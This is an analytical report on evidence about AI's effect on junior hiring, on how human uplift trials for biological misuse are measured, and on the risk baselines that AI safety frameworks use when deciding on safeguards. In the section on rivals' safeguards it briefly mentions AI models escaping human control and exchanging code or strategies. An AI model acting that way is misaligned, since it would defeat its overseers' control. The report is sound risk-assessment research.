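Lambert and Schindler applied this reasoning to 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In one of their main analyses, the junior share of hires fell by an extra 1.34 percentage points in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI. The corresponding figure for exposure to remote work was 1.69. When they estimated both together, holding the other kind of exposure constant for each, the AI figure dropped to 0.41 and the remote-work figure only to 1.42.

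They also matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. Junior hiring later fell further at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. They had no equally good data on which firms adopted AI. Some research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that firms that went remote were also quicker to adopt AI. If so, part of the apparent effect of remote work could be due to AI.

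Brynjolfsson and colleagues made similar adjustments to the payroll data, and got a different answer. These figures compare young people's employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Characteristic held constant | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
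| All three | −8.0 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and found that it explains little of the gap. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as ADP's records allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. So the choice of comparison occupations is not the only source of the disagreement. Lambert and Schindler took their hires mainly from online résumés and defined juniors by job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and defined them by age. The junior share can also fall without any loss of junior jobs if firms hire more senior people.

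Both teams have few occupations they could use to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. By one standard classification, only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list family therapists and mental health social workers among the occupations that people can do from home and that have relatively low AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler excluded all community and social service occupations, partly because hiring in them is often centralised. The exclusion may be justified, but it removes some of the most useful comparisons.

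Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation than remote work. Holding the share of graduates constant cuts the gap by half, and with all three adjustments the confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points. In each of the least exposed occupations, at most 35% of workers hold degrees, so none is comparable to a profession made up mostly of graduates. The smaller estimate is better if something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt young graduates. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably report both figures as a range.

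Iscenko and Millet (2026) also think the AI explanation is flawed, and say higher interest rates may have been to blame. The adjustment for interest rates barely changes the gap, but it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022.

The timing somewhat supports the sceptics. Deming (2026), in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, reads Lambert and Schindler's data as showing that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022. By the time ChatGPT appeared, the junior share was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. But Lambert and Schindler date the sharp break to late 2022. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay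 among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little relationship between AI exposure and pay, and argue that firms are adjusting through hiring.

The best evidence for AI's involvement comes from comparing exposed occupations with each other. Using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where AI mostly carries out tasks from those where it mostly assists. Young people's employment fell in the first group and showed no similar decline in the second. Remote work doesn't obviously explain that difference. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and the lasting fall in young people's employment could have several causes at once.

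With data on which firms adopted AI, and when, researchers could compare the same occupation across firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this because the firms in ADP's records are anonymous. Such a comparison would remove most of the differences between occupations such as programming and carpentry, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, just as the developers in He and colleagues' study did.

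## How does the control group's score affect the reported uplift?

Researchers measure uplift by comparing the scores of people with and without the AI system. They can subtract one score from the other or divide one by the other, and the choice can change which system appears to give more uplift. Suppose one model raises the success rate on a hard task from 2% to 6%, while another raises the success rate on an easier task from 40% to 60%. The first model triples the success rate but adds only 4 percentage points, while the second adds 20 points but multiplies the rate by only 1.5.

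### Counting expected harms

The number of extra attacks that would succeed because of a model depends on the difference:

extra successes = attempts × (rate with AI − rate without AI)

In 1,000 attempts, going from 2% to 6% produces 40 extra successes, and going from 40% to 60% produces 200. Researchers can get the same answers from a ratio, R, but only if they know the rate without AI:

extra successes = attempts × rate without AI × (R − 1)

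If an AI model triples the success rate, it adds 2 successes per 1,000 attempts when the rate without AI is 0.1%, and 600 when that rate is 30%. Readers can't work out how many successes the model adds from the ratio alone.

Ratios are more useful than differences when a trial covers just one step of an attack. Suppose a model raises the share of people who can write a workable plan from 25% to 60%, and 2% of people with a workable plan complete the remaining steps, with or without AI. The overall success rate then rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. The ratio is still 2.4, but the difference is 0.7 points instead of 35. Applying the trial's 35-point difference to real attackers would overstate the increase in their success rate by a factor of 50.

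This argument assumes that the model doesn't help with the other steps, and that people who needed AI to write the plan are as good at those steps as people who didn't. The second assumption seems doubtful. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and uses a probabilistic model to estimate it.

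A trial that measures only the success rate doesn't count people who attempt an attack only because AI makes it look feasible. If a model raises the success rate from 2% to 6% and the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500, successes rise from 20 to 90. Applying the 6% rate to the original 1,000 attempts would predict 60.

### Floors and ceilings

The control group's score limits how large the reported uplift can be. If the control group scores 25%, the group with AI can score at most four times as high, a difference of 75 percentage points. If the control group scores 5%, the limits are 20 times and 95 points.

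Results from the study of biology novices by Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters even within one study:

| Test | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
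| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

Virology troubleshooting has the largest ratio in the table but the smallest of the three gains in points.

The long virology task had a much higher control score, probably because the researchers gave every participant a published paper describing the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to read the right literature rather than find it, which left less for the LLMs to contribute. A ceiling can't be the whole explanation, since the control group still had 42 points to gain. We can infer little from this result about how much LLMs would help someone who had to find the paper.

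*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that few or none of the control group can complete, to avoid ceiling effects. If a task is too easy, researchers can make it harder by limiting the time, leaving out materials or mislabelling samples. The reasoning is sound, but researchers then partly choose the uplift ratio when they choose the task, because a harder task lowers the control score and the same gain in points produces a larger ratio.

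A task can also be so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI, which is called a floor effect. Low success rates in both groups limited what the Active Site trial could show about its primary outcome. A better solution, proposed in the same Los Alamos paper, is to split the task into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the previous one. Researchers can then see where AI helps even if almost nobody completes the whole task.

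### What one person can change

Ratios are especially unstable in small groups. Suppose 5 of 10 people succeed with AI. The reported uplift depends on how many of the 10 people in the control group succeed:

| Control group successes | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Undefined | 50 points |
| 1 of 10 | 5.0 | 40 points |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5 | 30 points |
| 3 of 10 | 1.7 | 20 points |
| 4 of 10 | 1.25 | 10 points |

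In a control group of 10, each extra success lowers the difference in success rates between the AI group and the control group by 10 percentage points, but going from one success to two halves the ratio of those rates. If people without AI really succeed 20% of the time, the control group will have exactly two successes in only about 30% of trials. In about 38% of trials it will have one or none, and the ratio will look at least twice as large as it would with two.

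The Los Alamos pilot had only five people in each group. Participants had to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria, make the bacteria produce proinsulin (a precursor of insulin), and prepare samples for a test to detect it. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. The success rates were 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3 and a difference of 40 percentage points.

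The paper then reports that four people with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded after a second attempt. But it also says that only one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two. The ratio is 1.3 if the control group's total was three and 2 if it was two, so a possible miscount of one person changes the result considerably. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

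Even the 3-to-1 result on the first attempt could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about half the time. With one success in the control group, all five people with ChatGPT would have had to succeed for the result to reach the usual 5% significance level.

The pilot's researchers accept that it was too small to produce a significant result. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for studies like theirs, because people vary so much and success is hard to measure. They prefer to collect detailed observations of how people use AI, which can show where a model helps and where it misleads. For example, an earlier version gave instructions to press a red button that didn't exist. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect might be, and the variation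 between people is a reason to recruit more participants.

### Four results that can't be ranked

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an earlier RAND study that used models available in summer 2023. Fifteen teams, most with three members, played attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks. The table lists this study with the Los Alamos pilot, the study by Zhang and colleagues, and a trial from the Claude Opus 4 system card in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon.

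| Study | Participants | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams, 4 without AI | Experts' ratings of a plan, from 1 to 9 | – | – | No significant difference (P = 0.64) | – |
| Anthropic | 8–10 people per group | Score for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Accuracy on biology tasks | About 5% | Over 17% | About 3.5 (odds ratio 4.16) | About 12 points |
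| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 5 people per group | Completing a laboratory task on the first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 points |

Zhang and colleagues found the largest ratio but the smallest of the three differences. Gupta and colleagues list the 2.53 and the 4.16 in a table of earlier research but leave out the control scores. Readers of that table might assume that LLMs helped more in the study with the larger number.

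The 4.16 is an odds ratio, so the relative increase it implies also depends on the starting rate. A group starting at 5% would rise to 18%, or 3.6 times its original rate, while a group starting at 50% would rise to 81%, or only 1.6 times. The confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the group starting at 5% might reach anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

The outcomes also differ, because Anthropic's percentages are average scores for written plans, not the share of people who wrote a plan that would work. Every participant in that trial made at least one critical error, so every group would have scored zero if Anthropic had counted only plans without critical errors.

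The RAND ratings can't be compared as ratios, because the scale starts at 1. A rise from 2 to 4 looks like a doubling, but if the scale ran from 0 to 8, the same plans would go from 1 to 3, which looks like a tripling. Mouton and colleagues combined the ratings for biology and operations by taking their geometric mean, so a plan that scored 9 for one and 1 for the other would get 3, instead of the arithmetic mean of 5. This reflects an attack's need for both, but it makes the scores even less like those in the other studies.

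All four control groups could use the internet without AI, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team calls the most easily accessible alternative to a model. But RAND's teams could not use printed material or sources in other languages, while the Los Alamos participants could ask an expert for help when they got stuck. The tasks ranged from answering questions to handling live bacteria, and the models spanned about two years of rapid progress. A larger figure in the table may reflect any of these differences instead of a more helpful model.

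### When a result is not significant

A study can produce a P value like the RAND study's 0.64 because the effect is tiny or because it has too few participants to detect a large one. The value doesn't mean there is a 64% chance that LLMs made no difference.

With only four internet-only teams and 11 others, the RAND study could have missed a substantial effect. A standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the teams' scores, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The teams also varied a great deal. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that partway through, RAND added a team with extensive LLM experience, whose average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. A single team is weak evidence, but Mouton and colleagues themselves concluded that who was on a team probably mattered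 much more than whether it had an LLM.

Mouton and colleagues therefore went too far when they concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the LLMs they tested. The comparison supports only their other finding, that they detected no significant difference. They did recommend more sensitive tests with more models and researchers.

To show that uplift is small, researchers need a confidence interval that excludes any uplift large enough to matter. Suppose a company decides before a trial that it will restrict a model if it raises attackers' success rate by 10 points or more:

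| Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −3 to 7 | No | The gain is probably below the limit |
| 2 points | −15 to 19 | No | The gain could be well above the limit |
| 6 points | 3 to 9 | Yes | There is a gain, but it is probably below the limit |
| 15 points | 11 to 19 | Yes | The gain is probably above the limit |

The top two trials have the same estimate and neither result is statistically significant, but only the trial with the narrow interval gives the company a reason to release the model.

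### Setting the threshold in advance

If a company waits for the results before choosing a threshold, it can pick whichever measure makes its model look safer. It can describe a rise from 2% to 6% as "only 4 points" and a rise from 40% to 60% as "only 1.5 times". McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. They also ask whether, before running the test, the company registered the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Gupta and colleagues set their rule in advance, requiring a significant difference of at least 10% of the scale.

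A threshold can still be impossible to reach in a particular trial. Anthropic decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. But the control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4 times. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores, 0.8 was also impossible, because the control group was only 75 points short of a perfect score. The control group would have had to average 20% or less for the trial to reach either 5 times or 0.8.

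The result was also close to the lower threshold. With a control score of 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% for Claude Opus 4 would have been an uplift of almost 2.9 times. Anthropic gives the control score as 25% ± 13%. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among nine people, the true average could plausibly be from about 15% to 35%. Even with the Opus 4 score held at 63%, the uplift would range from 4.2 times down to 1.8.

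Anthropic decided that an uplift of 2.53 times was close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. People using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and Anthropic concluded that this model did not need those safeguards.

Some thresholds don't use a control score. As an additional test, Gupta and colleagues compared experts' estimates of whether model-assisted plans would succeed with the record of real plots. Of 42 known radiological plots, three (7%) led to the use of a weapon. Experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans an average 23% chance of delivering one, which exceeded the threshold. Plans written with only a search engine might have exceeded it too, so the test can't show how much of the danger comes from the model, though it may help to show whether such plans are dangerous.

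### What companies report beside human trials

Few developers had published a trial with a human control group by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. However, Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild uplift that was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

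Companies also test models without human users, which is faster and cheaper. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 combined the planning trial with biology questions, long virology tasks for AI agents, and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. These tests often compare a model with experts, but a model that beats experts doesn't necessarily help a novice much.

Question sets also have a ceiling problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that models quickly passed expert scores and approached perfect marks on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. When scores are that high, the tests can't distinguish a more dangerous new model from its predecessor.

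Anthropic still used a human control group in 2026. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of the model. When tested alone on difficult virology questions, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, compared with 0.221 for experts.

The virology trial's scores imply an uplift of about 2.5 times, almost the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Mythos Preview could still be more helpful than Opus 4, because the trials used different tasks and a control score of 0.27 limits the ratio to 3.7. A comparison within the 2026 trial is more informative. People using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

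## Against which state of the world should a new model's added risk be measured?

A company can compare a new model with its predecessor, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, to see what one more release changes. It can also use a world without modern AI as the baseline, to see how much difference AI makes altogether. Companies use such comparisons to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the choice of baseline can determine whether they release a dangerous model with too little protection.

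### Five baselines for one model

Marginal risk is the risk above a chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines, including an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) draws a broader distinction between pre-AI baselines, which exclude modern AI systems, and post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available.

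In an invented example, 7% of would-be attackers would succeed if a company released its new model. The risk that the company reports depends on what it subtracts:

| Reference baseline | Attackers who succeed at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world without modern AI | 2% | 5 points |
| The world at a fixed past date | 3% | 4 points |
| The company's previous model | 5% | 2 points |
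| One competitor's model | 6% | 1 point |
| The riskiest model already available | 7% | 0 points |

A company that restricts any model with a marginal risk of 3 points or more would restrict this one if it measured risk against either of the first two baselines, and release it if it used any of the other three.

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Alaga and Chen give "2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI baseline, but going back to a fixed date also removes every other change since then, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or better computer security. Today's world without AI keeps those changes and removes only the AI, so it is the true counterfactual. However, nobody can observe that world, while there are records of the past.

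Williams and colleagues also list human performance as a baseline. It is useful for judging what a model can do, but it doesn't measure added risk.

### The case for subtracting anything

Suppose a trial finds that 20% of novices with a chatbot can complete a dangerous laboratory step, compared with 19% of novices with a search engine, so the chatbot adds only one percentage point. A company that attributed all 20 points to the chatbot might stop it from answering ordinary biology questions, which would prevent very little harm. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly argues that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model does more than match the effectiveness of existing tools.

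*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) for an early framework that applies this reasoning to open models. The framework compares the risks of open models with those of closed models and non-AI sources.

Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there are few records from which to calculate their probability, but researchers can still compare people who have a model with people who don't.

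Older industries set absolute limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for how much harm it is likely to cause. Until someone can estimate absolute risk from AI with similar confidence, subtracting a baseline is sensible, provided the baseline stays fixed.

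### How small increases accumulate

Alaga and Chen object to post-AI baselines, not to measuring marginal risk as such. They warn that each new model may look safe compared with the models before it, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

To see how, imagine ten releases that each raise the risk of an attack to 1.2 times its previous level. A company that restricts only models that raise risk by at least half over the riskiest existing one would release all ten. By then the risk would be

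1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

times what it was at the start. A company that restricted any model that brought risk to double its pre-AI level would have stopped at the fourth release, when the total reached 2.07.

The constant 20% is an assumption. An attacker's shortage of laboratory skill might limit the growth, or defences might improve. But the argument also holds for smaller increases. Ten successive increases of 5%, each probably too small for a trial to detect, would still raise risk by about 63%.

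European transport regulators use a moving baseline that doesn't let risk build up. Their principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be overall at least as good as the existing state of the art, so overall risk can't increase however many times the rule is applied. The problem with a moving baseline in AI comes from accepting a small increase in risk each time and then treating the new level as normal. Transport also differs from AI in that a new train may replace an old one, whereas a new AI model usually adds to the models that attackers can already use.

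Risk can also go uncounted by every company even when it doesn't grow gradually. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and either one alone would raise attackers' success rate from 2% to 6%. If one company withdrew its model, the rate would still be 6%, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, even though the two models together have added 4 percentage points.

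Courts have faced this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five owners liable.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls the concept "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". Its analogy is a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This analogy damages the case for marginal risk less than it appears to, because nearly all of a second laboratory's risk would still count as additional. If one such laboratory already exists, opening another raises the monthly chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%.

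Marginal risk is misleading when disaster is likely anyway, because each developer's marginal risk looks smaller the more reckless the others are. In the discussion below the post, one commenter reasons that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another replies with an example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing the harm. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one developer left the industry. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

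### What companies' frameworks allowed in October 2025

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company and date of its framework | Provision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures |
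| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may change its recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
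| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the first row describes the earlier version. Other companies may also have changed theirs.

The six provisions differ widely, and their existence isn't evidence that any company has weakened a safeguard because of a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI described when they might do so. Microsoft and Amazon described only how they measure a model's contribution, and Williams and colleagues say that Amazon's "existing tools" might include other models. But control participants in the Amazon and Nemesys study had a traditional search engine, which is much closer to a pre-AI baseline than a comparison with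 other models would be.

Meta's wording has the same weakness as the argument about the asbestos mines. If two models could each make an attack possible, the attack would still occur if only one of them were absent, so neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both broadened these provisions. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. A version from October 2024 dropped the emergency requirement. OpenAI's first framework had no such provision, but the company added one in 2025. Google DeepMind partly moved the other way. In September 2025 it removed a sentence that made its adoption of certain protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it kept other references to the rest of the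 industry.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks also differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often companies test their models, and how much buffer they leave before a threshold. Two companies could therefore choose the same baseline and still reach different decisions about the same model. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not even consistently specify which baseline they used.

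Commitment 6 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow companies to assess security risks relative to open models, according to Williams and colleagues. That makes sense for theft, since stealing a model gains an attacker little if an equally capable one is free to download. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety risks, such as harmful answers to users. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of their brief, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the code, which suggests that the text itself is ambiguous.

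### Why a company might weaken its safeguards

Anthropic argued in 2025 that if another developer had already passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be "small". OpenAI argued that another developer's unprotected model could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Google DeepMind likewise described some measures as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

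Safeguards also take time and money, and a company may fear losing customers to a less careful rival. Williams and colleagues point out that no framework states this motive openly. They add that strict safeguards can also benefit a company, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

OpenAI attached more conditions than Anthropic. It would have to rigorously confirm the other developer's position, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and to share information supporting that claim.

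That promise would prevent one kind of race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI and a competitor both made it, and a third developer had almost no safeguards. Both could weaken their safeguards, but not below the third developer's. They also could not keep weakening them in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other, and they can't both be. But the promise would still let everyone else weaken their safeguards to just above those of one careless developer.

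### Three judgements and how each can fail

A company would have to make three judgements before weakening a safeguard on these grounds. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would make them.

First, the company must establish that the rival's model has dangerous capabilities. This is hard even for a company's own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. A rival's published results may be incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. If a company overestimates a rival's model, it may weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

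Next, it must establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some protections secret, and outsiders may not detect them from a model's answers. Two companies can also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues think companies lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. A company may also overrate its own protections and underrate a rival's, especially if it wants to release a model sooner. Developers have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could make both judgements more reliable.

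Finally, the company must show that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Even if it has judged its rival correctly, the answer depends on the kind of harm:

- An accident can happen to anyone who uses a model, so total harm tends to grow with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to one user in 100,000, a rival's equally bad chatbot does nothing to protect the first chatbot's users.
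- If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also exchange code or strategies, which would make the total worse than the sum.
- With deliberate misuse, an attacker who can't use one model may switch to another, so here the companies' argument is at its strongest.

If a company had an 80% chance of making each of the three judgements correctly, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The 80% figure is invented, but the reliability of the overall conclusion depends on all three judgements.

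Williams and colleagues conclude that companies should not accept this practice as standard without much more analysis and public discussion. They also report that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum has warned that marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". Their brief has not been officially peer reviewed, and it relies on reading policies rather than observing decisions.

### Models that nobody can recall

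Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer can't take the model back or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, say that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative but should not be the only comparison. They warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. They object most strongly to judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one, which they call "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A company that later finds it misjudged a closed model can shut off access, but it can't do this with an open one.

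Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, take a more permissive approach. The organisations behind their framework are Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They recommend comparing an open-weight release with existing tools and proprietary models, and adjusting the amount of testing to the result:

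| Capability of the open-weight model | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| Equal to the best closed models | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below the best closed models | Simplified testing and self-governance by the community and industry |

The approach saves effort on models that add little risk, but the best closed models improve every year. Suppose an open-weight model is always half as risky as the riskiest closed one, whose risk rises by 20% ten times, as in the earlier example. After the tenth increase, the open model would be about 3.1 times as risky as the riskiest closed model was at the start, yet it might still qualify for simplified testing.

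A closed model's full capability is also a poor baseline if its safeguards work. For example, a closed model might let 10% of attackers succeed if it answered every question, but only 3% with its safeguards in place. If an open-weight model without working safeguards lets 8% succeed, it raises the attackers' success rate by 5 percentage points, even though it is less capable than the closed model. A baseline for misuse should therefore reflect the help attackers can get from existing models, not the most those models could provide.

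Tse and colleagues address part of this problem elsewhere in the framework, where they say developers should treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one, and should test what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it by further training. Raman and colleagues similarly suggest setting the limit for open-weight models about halfway to human expert level. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that small increases can compound, and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. The two documents therefore differ less on the danger than on how much weight to give the current frontier when deciding how closely to examine a release.

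A release that adds no risk today can add risk later. Suppose an existing closed model lets 6% of attackers succeed, and an open-weight model with the same effect comes out beside it. The marginal risk on that day is zero. A year later, the closed model's developer adds safeguards that would have cut the rate to 3%, but attackers can now use the open model, so the rate stays at 6%. The open release now adds three percentage points of risk. A developer that compares its model only with what exists on release day will miss this added risk.

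Developers also have options between full release and no release. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 before the developer widened access and published the weights. A delay like this gives the developer time to correct its estimate of marginal risk before full release.

### Putting a pre-AI baseline into numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to estimate how much harm LLMs add to a world without them. They begin by choosing a specific scenario, with a type of attacker, a target and a method. They then divide the risk into parts:

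annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the steps before it. The researchers first estimate each part for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using historical rates, incident reports and case studies. A specialist reviews every scenario.

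Next, experts estimate the same parts for attackers with LLMs. Murray and colleagues show them tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could solve every task up to a given one. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasoning, and then revise their answers. For each estimate, they give a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. A simulation then draws thousands of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of annual harm.

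The following figures are invented, but they show the arithmetic for an attack that locks a company's files until it pays a ransom:

| | No LLMs | Last year's model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 40% | 40% | 40% |
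| Successful attacks each year | 20 | 46 | 69 |
| Annual loss at $200,000 per attack | $4.0 million | $9.2 million | $13.8 million |

The new model's marginal risk is $9.8 million a year relative to the pre-AI baseline and $4.6 million relative to last year's model. One exercise can produce both figures because the experts give estimates for several levels of capability. A government with a limit on total losses from AI needs the first figure, while the second shows what the new release would change if attackers already had last year's model. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

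A breakdown like this also shows where the harm comes from. In the example, the new model raises an attempt's chance of success from 4% to 7.2%, less than double the pre-AI rate, and the number of attempts nearly doubles, from 500 to 960.

The quality of the baseline depends on the records. Cybercrime leaves many, but there have been so few biological attacks that their records provide little more than an upper limit on the rate. For scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, Murray and colleagues say there is no baseline of this kind, because the hazard doesn't exist without AI. Recent records are also becoming less useful as evidence about a world without LLMs, since some of the attackers in them will have used one.

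To test their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one expert spotting planted errors doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

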